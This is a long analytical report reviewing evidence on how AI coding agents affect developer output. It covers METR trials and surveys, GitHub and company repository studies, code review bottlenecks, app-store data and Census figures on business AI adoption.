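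METR also looked closely at the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described abilities that METR doubted current agents had. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected the gain was more in quantity than in value. The last two gave too little information to judge.

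Most respondents were reasonably consistent, and METR removed only ten of the original 359 for suspicious answers, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Looking back, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, in the middle of the trial in which AI slowed developers down. The survey and the trial don't strictly conflict, because the two groups did different work and value is not the same as time. Still, the developers in that trial wrongly believed that AI had sped them up by a similar amount. The survey respondents put the gain at 2 times for March 2026 and expected 2.5 times a year later. This upward trend may be more trustworthy than any single estimate, provided that people exaggerate by about the same factor each time.

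Surveys have generally found larger gains than experiments, but part of that gap may reflect real improvement in the tools, since most of the comparable experiments used tools from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys came later. Only the first METR trial measured both beliefs about speedup and actual times for the same people.

METR tried to check the survey answers by asking what people would give up to keep AI tools for one month. The median respondent said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary, which METR considers weak evidence of a large gain. It had to use Claude to estimate salaries, and some respondents offered more than their entire estimated pay. An employee's offer also may not reflect the value of the work, because most of that value goes to the employer. Someone might pay simply because work without AI has become unpleasant, as it had for the developers who left the second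 trial.

Informal polls are less reliable still. In October 2026, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, which was examining the company at the time, treated such polls as very weak evidence. Employees had put little effort into their answers, and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

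METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers who have to decide whether AI tools are worth their cost. It would also like to survey the same people repeatedly, to compare this year's forecasts with next year's answers. Its most demanding suggestion is to ask people how much money they would accept to give up AI for a month, and then remove access for some of them.

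## What repository and company data show between code and finished software

METR timed single tasks in its trials and asked people in its surveys how much they thought AI had helped. Neither method could show what happened to code after the developer finished it. Code repositories and company systems also record the later steps, including how long a change waited for review and whether a release followed. Several large studies from 2026 use these records. All of them find that AI tools increase the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software, but their estimates of both increases differ widely.

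### Matching developers with counterparts from a year earlier

Demirer and colleagues, who studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, found the largest effects on code. They determined when each developer adopted a tool using different evidence for each type. For autocomplete, they used the start of a Copilot subscription in 2022, when Copilot offered only autocomplete. For interactive agents, they used Microsoft's internal usage records and the first appearance of a CLAUDE.md file, which contains a project's instructions for Claude Code. For autonomous agents, they used the first pull request with a label showing that an agent had opened it.

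They then paired each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool, had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier, and had made a similar number of commits in the preceding weeks. Suppose a developer starts using Claude Code in October 2025 and goes from 4 commits a week to 9, a rise of 125%, while her counterpart went from 4 to 4.4 after October 2024, a rise of 10%. This pair contributes the difference, 115%, to the estimated effect. The counterparts in 2024 could already use autocomplete and chatbots, so the figures for agents measure the gain over the tools that were common a year earlier.

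People often use a new tool intensively at first and then use it less. Adopters of interactive agents made 259% more commits in the first week than expected from the comparison, but by weeks 21 to 30 the gain had fallen to 109%. The main results use the later weeks.

To check whether busy spells explained the gains, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two products without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, a tool for packaging software so that it runs on any computer. Commits spiked with both products, but most of the spike faded within about five weeks. The long-run increase was 14% for GitHub Pro, which they count as no effect, and 23% for Docker, which may itself make people more productive. A bias of that size would explain only a small part of the 109% gain for interactive agents, but it could explain much more of the 36% gain for autocomplete.

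Other checks also support the GitHub estimates. Adopters and their counterparts followed similar paths in the weeks before adoption, and the gains from AI tools did not fade over 30 weeks. Demirer and colleagues also cite agreement with the randomised Copilot trials at Microsoft, Accenture and the electronics manufacturer, but that agreement is loose. The trials found 26% more pull requests and 14% more commits, while the GitHub comparison finds 11% and 36%. The trials were too imprecise to contradict the GitHub figures, but they don't confirm them either.

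### From lines of code to releases

The table gives the separate effect of each generation of tools on six kinds of output. Cumulative effects are the sums across each row.

| Output per developer | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
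| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | +30% |

Demirer and colleagues estimate that autocomplete increases commits by about 40%, rising to 140% with interactive agents added and 180% with autonomous agents as well. They compare the 180% with increases of 50% in projects and 30% in releases. But the 180% includes the effect of autonomous agents and the 30% doesn't, because these agents don't publish releases themselves and the paper doesn't estimate whether their users publish more. A fairer comparison leaves autonomous agents out, and the drop is still steep, from roughly 140% more commits to 30% more releases.

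The widely quoted rises of 741% in lines of code, 65% in pull requests and 20% in releases come from the column for interactive agents alone. No single group of developers experienced the summed increases, because the autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed in 2022 and the agent figures from people who started in 2025.

Each figure is an average of individual percentage changes, which gives a barely active developer as much weight as a full-time one. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. In the real data on interactive agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits and the most active quarter 62% more. Weighting the four quarters by their original output gives a rise of about 70% in total commits instead of 109%.

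Demirer and colleagues also had to exclude developers with no release in the weeks before adoption from the release analysis, because a percentage change needs a starting value above zero. This removed most of the sample. Of the 17,346 Claude Code adopters in the commit analysis, for example, only 2,800 remain. The release analysis therefore misses people who published their first release with an agent's help, which could make AI look less useful than it was. The remaining developers are probably more active than average, and active developers gain less at every stage, so some of the fall from 109% to 20% may come from comparing different people.

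Release counts also don't measure what each release contains. A project that publishes monthly can put twice as many features into each release without publishing more often.

The release gain also varies by tool. It was 29% for adopters of Claude Code, 1.3% for adopters of Copilot's interactive agent (give or take about 16 percentage points) and 0.2% for adopters of OpenAI's Codex (give or take about 8 points). Demirer and colleagues point out that Claude Code's adopters may simply have been more skilled.

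### How this pattern gives an elasticity of 0.25

Demirer and colleagues treat software production as a chain of stages. Lines go into files, files into commits, and so on up to releases. At each stage, people combine the material from the stage below with their own effort. Here the elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how well more material can make up for a shortage of that effort. If the stage below produces G times as much as before and people put in the same effort as before, the next stage produces

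G′ = [θ G^ρ + 1 − θ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives 1% more material. The exponents differ from those in Kwa's formula for a researcher's output because Kwa lets people move their time to wherever it is worth most, while this version keeps everyone's effort at each stage fixed. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that this is a major simplification.

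They fitted σ and θ to the autocomplete results alone. Autocomplete helps only with writing lines, so in the model any gain at later stages must have come up the chain. The best fit is σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.75, which makes ρ equal to −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines by 3.28, so the predicted gain for files is

[0.75 × 3.28^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3) ≈ 1.55

or 55% more files, against the 51% they measured. Putting 1.55 back into the formula gives the prediction for commits, and so on up the chain. For comparison, the last column of the table sets σ to 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, with θ chosen so that releases come out right.

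| Stage | Measured gain | σ = 0.25, θ = 0.75 | σ = 1, θ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | (starting point) | (starting point) |
| Files changed | 51% | 55% | 105% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 55% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 30% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 17% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 10% |

Both versions can match the final figure, but they differ in where the gain shrinks. With σ = 1, each stage passes on the same fraction of the gain (measured in logarithms). With σ well below 1, most of the loss comes at the first stage, where people receive far more material than they can handle. The measured gain falls from 228% to 51% in one step, so a low σ fits better.

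If the calculation starts from files instead of lines, a Cobb-Douglas version with θ = 0.7 fits about as well as the version with σ = 0.25. The first predicts gains of 33%, 22%, 15% and 10% for the remaining stages, and the second predicts 29%, 19%, 13% and 9%. The measured gains are 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%. The evidence for strong complementarity therefore depends mostly on line counts, the least trustworthy of the six measures.

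Demirer and colleagues reply that wordy AI code can't explain the autocomplete results, because the developer accepts or rejects every suggestion. But developers don't keep all the code they accept. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of activity logs from 400 developers who used AI in their code editors and 400 who did not. The AI users wrote much more code and also deleted much more. In earlier work that the paper cites, developers later deleted about 18% of the AI code they had accepted and heavily rewrote another 7%. Lines that a developer saves and then replaces increase the count of lines changed without adding to the software.

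With the fitted values, even an unlimited supply of lines of code would raise releases by only 9.4%, barely more than the 9.1% the model predicts for autocomplete. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so within this model they must help with more than writing lines. When Demirer and colleagues applied the fitted values to interactive agents, the model predicted only about a third of the measured gains in files, commits and pull requests. They take the shortfall as a sign that agents also do some of the work at those later stages. This is plausible, but the formula was fitted to a 2022 tool and might also fail in 2025 because σ and θ had changed, or because software development doesn't follow such a chain.

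A blogger's critique of Demirer and colleagues makes the last of these objections, that economists are imposing a tidy hierarchy on messy, non-linear work. Demirer and colleagues call their production function highly stylised and their estimate suggestive. An elasticity of 0.25 is a reasonable summary of how autocomplete's gains shrank, but it is too fragile to use in a forecast of AI research.

### What happened in whole companies

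Public GitHub data leaves out most commercial software. Fiona Chen and James Stratton, PhD candidates in economics at Harvard, studied companies using data from Jellyfish, a platform companies use to measure their engineering teams. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, their data covers 300 million work events from 2021 to March 2026 at over 700 software companies with more than 700,000 employees.

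TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* describes an event study of companies that adopted AI at different times. The researchers dated each company's adoption from direct measures of AI use and from its GitHub activity, and they distinguished AI assistants from agents that write and submit code on their own.

After companies adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The rate at which they completed tasks and major features in planning systems such as Jira did not change significantly. Those tasks didn't become larger or more complex either, which matters because companies could have used AI to do harder work rather than more work. Chen and Stratton write in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?* that champions of AI tools hope engineers will move on to more creative and complex work, while critics fear companies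 will just demand more code.

The two studies may agree, because the one that found "no significant change" in completed tasks could have missed a small increase. Press reports of that study give no margin of error for the result. In the GitHub data, interactive agents raised releases by about a fifth as much as they raised commits. At that ratio, a 20% rise in commits would mean about 4% more finished work, which is hard to detect.

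The extra code seems to have stalled in review. The average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Reviewers left 35% more comments on each pull request, and the share of pull requests they sent back for changes nearly doubled.

These increases multiply. A company that opened 100 pull requests a week, each waiting 7.03 days, would have about 100 waiting at any time. With 123 a week, each waiting 10.48 days, it would have about 184. Total comments would rise by about 66% (1.23 × 1.35). The share of employees who review code grew by only 14%, so each reviewer would handle about 46% more comments if the number of staff stayed the same. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment.

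By March 2026, 80% of the companies used AI for review in some form, but agents wrote only 23% of the review comments. In Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026), Chen and Stratton expect much of the bottleneck to shrink if AI code improves enough to need less checking, but their data didn't yet show this.

Data from CircleCI, a company that runs automatic tests on new code, weakly support the Harvard results. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports that CircleCI analysed 28 million test runs across thousands of teams. The number of runs rose by 59%, but the median team's activity on the main version of its code fell by 7%, and the share of successful builds dropped to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. The support is weak because CircleCI sells testing services and the figures don't separate teams that use AI from teams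 that don't.

### A company that set out to double its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. He and colleagues obtained the company's records for January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

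The company nearly doubled the figure in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. The announcement had little direct effect. Developers' pull requests rose by about 12% when they started using Cursor or Claude Code and kept rising with further use. With strict controls for other changes in each calendar month, the estimated gain was 1.5 times at developers' actual accumulated use and reached 2 times only after about nine months of use.

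These estimates come from an event study that compares each developer's output with their own earlier output, because the early adopters already produced far more pull requests than their colleagues before they had AI. The analysis used 113 developers who never adopted a tool to estimate how output was changing for other reasons.

He and colleagues found little sign that developers were splitting their pull requests, though a public target gave them a reason to. The extra pull requests were larger than before, and a bigger share of them added features or fixed bugs. The shift towards features and bug fixes suggests real work, though the larger size could just reflect wordy AI code. Developers also worked on more days, but this explains at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests.

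He and colleagues regard the gain as an upper bound for other companies, because this one paid for AI tools without limiting users or token budgets, encouraged experiments, and already sold products with AI features. Companies using better tools than those of that period could exceed the bound. Even at this company, the gain was concentrated in code repositories created since 2022 and was barely present in older ones. This fits METR's first trial, where AI slowed developers down in large projects that were about ten years old on average.

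Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. But at the companies Chen and Stratton studied, reviewers wrote more comments and changes waited longer. A target based on merged pull requests gives everyone a reason to get them merged quickly, which may explain the difference.

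Developers reversed merged changes no more often than before, and repairs after merging also stayed flat. These measures cover only faults that somebody noticed. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and its engineers examined fewer of them closely. The gradual problems Borg and colleagues warn of, such as a build-up of unnecessary code, might not have appeared yet.

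Automated review may not relieve the people who remain responsible. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, tested whether developers who used AI for reviewing, or who saw more AI comments on the code they reviewed, had less difficulty with the volume of reviews. It found no such correlation on any of four measures. The most overloaded reviewers may be the quickest to adopt AI review, which could hide a benefit. Only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review, so the study had almost no non-users for comparison.

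### Is the extra code worse?

Findings on code quality differ. He and colleagues summarise earlier research, some of it their own, that followed open-source projects after they adopted Cursor and found a persistent trade-off between speed and quality. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that pull requests by five autonomous agents in popular repositories contained known signs of security weakness no more often than human ones did, and needed no more follow-up work per line.

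The five agents differed from each other much more than agents as a group differed from people. Developers reversed the best agent's changes at about half the human rate and the worst agent's at about 1.3 times the human rate (these are odds ratios, which are nearly equal to ratios of rates when reversals are rare). A finding about "AI-generated code" in general can therefore depend on which agents are in the sample, and also on the size of their changes. Claude Code's pull requests scored worse on several measures, but they were also about eight times as large as those of the other groups.

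Agents may also get good results because developers give them small, well-specified tasks and keep the difficult ones for themselves. *Not All Agents Are Equal* cannot distinguish this explanation from the possibility that agents write cautious, conventional code.

Total upkeep depends on the amount of code as well as its quality per line. If AI-written code needs as much follow-up work per line as human-written code, a company with 30% more code has 30% more follow-up work. The time developers later spend maintaining AI-written code reduces the time it frees up.

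### Why the estimates differ so much

*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a trained classifier to detect AI-written Python functions in over 30 million commits by 160,097 GitHub developers. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. The resulting increase in developers' quarterly code contributions was 3.6%, the lowest figure here.

| Study | Whose output | Measure | Estimated change |
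|---|---|---|---|
| *Who is using AI to code?* | GitHub developers in general | Code contributions | +3.6% |
| Chen and Stratton, as UA.News reports | Whole companies with agents | Commits | +20% |
| He and colleagues | AI users at one company | Pull requests | +12% at first, about +100% after nine months |
| Demirer and colleagues | Adopters of interactive agents on GitHub | Commits | +109% |

Much of this gap comes from who is included in each average. A company's total includes employees who never use the tool, and the 3.6% reflects the modest share of code that AI was writing at the time. If the effect grew in proportion to that share, developers who wrote all their Python with AI would contribute about 12% more (3.6 ÷ 0.29), still far below 109%. Classifier errors also tend to shrink the estimated effect, while the 109% gives extra weight to occasional developers.

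The studies also differ on why the gains grow. The gains build up as each developer uses AI more, according to He and colleagues. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models mattered more than practice. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, they found that the gain dipped and levelled off through two versions of Anthropic's Opus model, then jumped after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. The gain from autocomplete showed no such growth in 2022, when the model behind it stayed the same.

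Neither study can fully separate the effect of practice from that of better models, because developers gained experience while the models improved. He and colleagues also couldn't see which models developers used. Developers at a company that adopts AI today should benefit almost at once if better models explain the gains, but may need most of a year if practice does.

Reports on review times conflict too. Before the Harvard study grew to 700 companies, Jellyfish described a preliminary version covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. That version also found no significant increase in finished features, but Jellyfish said its own data showed pull requests moving faster. A conference talk (AI Engineer, 2025) also reported more pull requests and less time to merge them, with autonomous agents accounting for less than 0.2% of pull requests. The reports may conflict because interactive tools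 helped developers finish and revise their changes faster, and review slowed only when agents began to submit large amounts of code. However, Jellyfish sells the software that collects the data, and its remark about speed wasn't based on a comparison with companies that had no AI.

### What self-selection leaves open

In all these studies, people or companies chose when to adopt AI. Matching and before-and-after comparisons remove stable differences, such as a developer's skill or a company's size, but not the effects of other changes that happen at the same time as adoption.

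A developer may install an agent because she is starting a new project, when code grows quickly. At the company with the 2× target, someone might use AI more because of a heavy workload. Heavier workloads could also explain part of the result in a study cited by He and colleagues, in which 16,223 Microsoft engineers produced about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. The data can also understate AI's effect if teams turn to it because they have fallen behind.

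A company that adopts agents may also reorganise its teams or hire more junior staff in the same quarter, and any of these changes could lengthen review times. By March 2026, 95% of the companies in the Harvard study had adopted agents, which left few for comparison. The effect of agents is therefore hardest to evaluate in the latest months, when the tools were best.

Selection casts more doubt on the size of each gain than on the finding that gains shrink on the way to a release. Demirer and colleagues compared several outputs with the same method, and a busy spell that inflated commits would probably inflate releases too. But their tests of GitHub Pro and Docker also showed some shrinkage between lines of code and releases, though from much smaller gains. Whenever developers become more active, with or without AI, some of the extra activity apparently never reaches users. Part of the gap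 between code and releases may therefore be a normal feature of software work that AI has enlarged, rather than a new bottleneck in reviewing AI-written code.

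## Does cheaper software bring wider use of AI?

The adoption route also requires firms and individuals to use the extra AI applications, which may go unused after release. Separate studies cover developers' use of the tools, what happens to new apps, and how many firms use AI.

### Why cheaper code could spread AI

A language model usually needs other software around it before a company can do much with it. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the systems that choose what people see on social media. General machine-learning models power these systems, but programmers still write the business rules, the screens and other parts, which can total about a million lines of code. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that better models don't remove the work of building applications. But if much of that work is writing code, a tool that writes code could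 make applications a lot cheaper to build.

The same applies to the code that connects a model to an old system, such as our insurer's claims database.

Cheap code also makes it worthwhile to build software for very few users. A tool for eight claims handlers might not be worth building if it takes a developer a month, but it might be if it takes an afternoon. Narayanan and Kapoor observe in their 2026 essay on software engineers that people already create one-off utilities that made no sense to build before. One of the claims handlers could even build the tool herself with an agent, and she would then be using AI even if the finished tool contained none.

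How far this raises adoption depends on code's share of the total cost and how strongly demand responds to changes in that total. Suppose the insurer's project would cost $200,000, with $80,000 going to code and the rest to choosing what to build, legal review, testing with staff and training. If coding tools cut the cost of the code to a quarter, or $20,000, the whole project costs $140,000, which is 30% less. If demand for such projects rises by 2% for each 1% fall in cost, firms will start about twice as many (0.7^−2 ≈ 2.04). If demand rises by only 0.5% for each 1% fall, they will start about 20% more.

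Narayanan and Kapoor describe demand for software as highly price elastic, meaning it responds strongly to price, so even a modest saving could bring many more applications. But they are talking about software in general, and none of the studies below estimates the saving or the response of demand to price for AI applications.

### Why cheaper code may not be enough

Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because they think safety, organisational change and human learning limit how fast people can adopt it.

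Safety matters most where mistakes can cause serious harm. One example is a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so it partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. A coding tool could have helped Epic build the same faulty predictor sooner.

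Electricity is a precedent for the organisational change that a new technology can require. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when they rearranged whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. They had to work out these changes by experiment.

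People also take time to learn what a tool is good for, and much of what an organisation knows is not written down where a model could read it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect each sector, and sometimes each organisation, to learn this separately. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they stress that having access to a tool does not mean using it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

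The 2025 essay mentions AI-assisted coding mainly as a case where test scores mislead, since AI excelled at self-contained problems but seemed to have a modest effect on real software engineering. That judgment predates most of the evidence on agents. The guide considers the more extreme possibility that AI improves its own design, and argues that a better design can't remove obstacles outside the system. It also argues that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that earlier technology had already made fast, while regulation and other outside constraints keep the real bottlenecks in place.

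In their 2026 essay on coding agents, Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect lawyers, for example, to soon build most legal software themselves. People hoped for this with the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, but it never happened, because the hard part was making good decisions and taking responsibility for the result. They distinguish *vibe coding*, where the user doesn't supervise the agent or check its code, from engineering in which a person stays in control. In one dataset they cite, vibe-coded commits introduced security weaknesses at nine times the rate of commits by people alone. The developers in that dataset volunteered to share their sessions, so the exact ratio may not hold elsewhere.

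But cheap software could loosen some of these limits. If factory owners had to find the production line by experiment, the cost of an experiment matters. Rebuilding a factory is expensive, while an insurer with coding agents might try five versions of a claims tool in the time it used to take to build one. It could also fit the tool to its existing procedures, and so have less to reorganise. New firms have no old procedures to change. According to the guide, even high-risk professions consist mostly of mundane tasks, such as transcribing a doctor's dictated notes, so many uses of AI don't need as much proof as a sepsis predictor does.

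This reply is weaker where the slow part of an experiment is waiting for its result. However quickly the insurer wrote the code, it can't learn how often its tool wrongly rejects claims until customers have had time to appeal. Similarly, self-driving cars took over two decades because companies could not safely put many untested versions on the road. Second Thoughts mentions a suggestion that AI with superhuman coding skills might have picked up general abilities that let it learn other work with little feedback. If so, it would need fewer such experiments, but that is speculation about future systems.

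The US Chamber of Commerce Foundation and Ipsos surveyed American small businesses. MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that 47% of workers named privacy or security as a barrier to using AI, 41% said it was unclear how AI applied to their business, and 41% cited a lack of skills. A cheap software prototype might show a firm how AI applies to it, but it would not improve privacy and might make security worse.

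The same survey suggests that much adoption doesn't depend on new software. Among workers who used AI, 64% said they mainly used it for personal tasks such as drafting and summarising, which any chatbot can do. Only 6% used it to automate a process with little human involvement, which is the use most likely to need custom code.

### Do developers take up the tools?

Developers have adopted coding agents quickly. *Agentic Much?* searched 129,134 GitHub projects for traces of more than 50 agents, such as instruction files written for an agent or commits that name one as co-author. At the end of October 2025, 7.89% of projects contained such files. Counting commits as well, the researchers estimate that 15.85% to 22.60% of projects had adopted an agent, most of them within the previous eight months.

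Younger projects were more likely to have adopted a coding agent, but large, mature projects had done so about as often as small ones. The estimate misses developers who turn off the traces that agents leave. It also counts a project as an adopter whether agents write most of its code or almost none. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude Code was named in over 5% of all public GitHub commits by early 2026, which is probably also an undercount.

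Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) work at Microsoft, where they could see who had the chance to use an agent and decided against it, which public traces can't show. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* follows tens of thousands of the company's engineers from 5 January to 29 April 2026, as Microsoft introduced Claude Code and a similar agent, GitHub's Copilot CLI. The engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the study measures the uptake and effect of an additional tool.

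To study adoption, Murphy-Hill and colleagues looked only at Copilot CLI and left out engineers with access to Claude Code. They counted engineers who used the tool on at least 5 of the first 14 days as staying with it. The table shows how the odds of trying the tool and of staying with it differed between groups.

| Engineers compared | Odds of trying the tool | Odds of staying with it |
|---|---|---|
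| Over a quarter of colleagues under the same manager's manager used it, against none | +216% | +66% |
| Direct manager used it, against did not | +82% | +22% |
| Used Copilot in the editor on over 60 days in the previous 13 weeks, against never | +83% | about −12% to −15% |
| Created two or more pull requests a week, against none | +34% | +31% |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and +216% means the odds are 3.16 times as high. If an engineer with no such colleagues had a 2% chance of first trying the tool in a given week, an otherwise similar engineer with many would have a chance of about 6%.

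Colleagues' use was the strongest predictor of who tried the tool, while seniority and years at the company were much weaker predictors. But colleagues' use may not have been the cause. Similar engineers tend to work together, and a manager might have told a whole group to try it. Murphy-Hill et al. compared engineers within the same week and the same broad division, which rules out company-wide and division-wide campaigns as explanations, but not these two possibilities.

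Adopters of either tool then merged 24% more pull requests than expected (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The researchers estimated the expected number by using 461 days of earlier data to measure how adopters' output moved with that of engineers who never used the tools, then projecting that relationship forward. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened the previous October and found no effect (−1.1%, interval −10.6% to +8.6%).

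The gain lasted for the four months of the study. It was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In an earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects, the initial gain had disappeared by the third month.

Individual engineers also merged more in weeks when they used the tools more. The increase ranged from 15% with three days of use to 50% with five or more. This evidence is weaker, because heavier workloads could explain part of the increase. Engineers merged 25% more in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11% more with Claude Code, but this comparison deserves even more caution because they may have used the two tools for different work. The researchers disclose that Microsoft sells AI tools and owns GitHub, which makes Copilot CLI.

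Uptake also depends on employers. Shortly after the study period, Microsoft announced that it would end most engineers' Claude Code licences and move those engineers to Copilot CLI. Heavy use can also be expensive. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a report in *Fortune* that Meta's heaviest user averaged 281 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) in 30 days. At $5 per million tokens, that would cost about $1.4 million.

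### How a tool can spread without saving time

High uptake doesn't prove that the tools save time. Developers never see how long the same task would have taken without AI, so they judge by how fast and how tiring the work feels. In METR's 2025 trial, these impressions were wrong on average, but most of the developers kept using the tool. Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* quotes a developer who now works only through Claude Code. The developer prefaces his estimate with "If I had to guess" and says that what used to be a week's work now takes two days.

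People may also have good reasons to prefer a slower tool. One senior Microsoft developer said coding assignments often took 5 to 10 prompts to clarify what he wanted, plus several more to fix errors, with each round taking 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, the clarifications alone would take 50 minutes to two and a half hours. He still found the tool useful because he could review code or attend meetings while it worked.

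The Microsoft data suggest that people are more likely to try a tool when they see colleagues using it. If so, a tool can spread through a company before anybody has measured its effect, since watching a colleague use an agent doesn't show how many hours it saved or lost.

Coding tools can spread without any real saving, and their spread is already wider use of AI, at least among developers. The rest of the adoption route depends on real savings, because an insurer's project only becomes cheaper if developers spend less time on it or if lower-paid people can do the work.

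### Do new apps find users?

To see whether extra software reaches the public, Demirer and colleagues collected monthly data from four large app marketplaces. They measured early use by the ratings or downloads each month's new apps received in their first three months. They counted an app as having almost no audience if it had fewer than 10 ratings on Apple's store, 100 downloads on Google Play or 10 downloads on the Chrome Web Store for browser add-ons.

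| Marketplace | New apps per month | Total early use of new apps | Share with almost no audience during 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 until early 2025, then about 100,000 by April 2026 | Roughly flat | Rose from 79% to 86% |
| Google Play | About 42,000 in January 2025, most recently about 60,000 | Roughly flat | Rose slightly |
| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 in 2023, most recently about 13,000 | Falling, as it was before 2025 | Rose from 18% to 31% |
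| SourceForge (desktop software) | No acceleration | No data | No data |

The paper's summary says that use failed to rise in all four marketplaces, but its data on use cover only three. The rise in new apps is also uneven. Google Play received over 120,000 new apps a month in 2020, so its recent rise is only a partial recovery. Growth on the Chrome Web Store began in 2024, before agents were common, though autocomplete may have helped developers write such small programs.

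Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations for why app use stayed flat. The first is that the new apps are not good enough. AI makes it easier to write and publish an app, but developers still have to test it, polish it and find out what users want. Because building an app takes less work, developers may also finish weaker projects they would once have dropped. The second is that people have limited time and attention. Even if the new apps were as good as the old ones, twice as many of them would compete for the same users, who find apps through the same search rankings and recommendations. The data cannot separate these explanations.

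The paper also argues that users did not benefit by switching to new apps that suited them better, because a growing share of new apps had almost no audience. The figures don't fully support this. On Apple's store, the share of new apps that reached ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%. If the number of new apps doubled over the same time, the number that reached ten ratings would still have risen by a third (2 × 14 ÷ 21 ≈ 1.33), giving users more successful new apps to choose from.

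Three months may also be too short for an app to find its users, and the data include barely a year of apps released since agents came into use. More importantly for the adoption route, app stores show little of the software that matters most to it. A tool for eight claims handlers would never appear in one, and if it did, it would count as a failure even if all eight used it every day. Narayanan and Kapoor expect business software to have much more room to grow than consumer apps, because firms can still automate many manual processes. The store data also don't separate apps that contain AI from those that don't.

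### Do more firms use AI?

The most regular figures on AI use by American firms come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, explains that each round goes to 200,000 of 1.2 million businesses, so each business answers every twelve weeks. In November 2025 the Bureau changed its question from asking about AI in "producing goods or services" to asking about AI in any business function, which includes office work such as marketing. The reported share jumped, and figures from before and after the change are not comparable.

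On the broader question, about 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that republishes the Census data, gives a newer figure of 24.6% for 21 September to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3% for 3–16 November 2025. That is a rise of about 42% in under eleven months.

Large firms are more likely to use AI. In Willison's averages for the latest surveys, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use it. Because most firms are small, the share of firms that use AI understates the share of people who work at one. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, gives the share of firms as 18% for November 2025 to January 2026, but 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

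More firms are therefore using AI, but these figures can't tell us how much coding tools contributed, for several reasons.

- Better models may explain part of the rise, and so may the AI features that software companies added to products firms already had.
- The question doesn't distinguish between kinds of use. A shop owner who asks a chatbot to write an advertisement counts the same as an insurer with a custom claims system.
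- A firm whose developers use a coding agent may answer yes for that reason alone, so the survey can mix up adoption of coding tools with the wider adoption they might cause.

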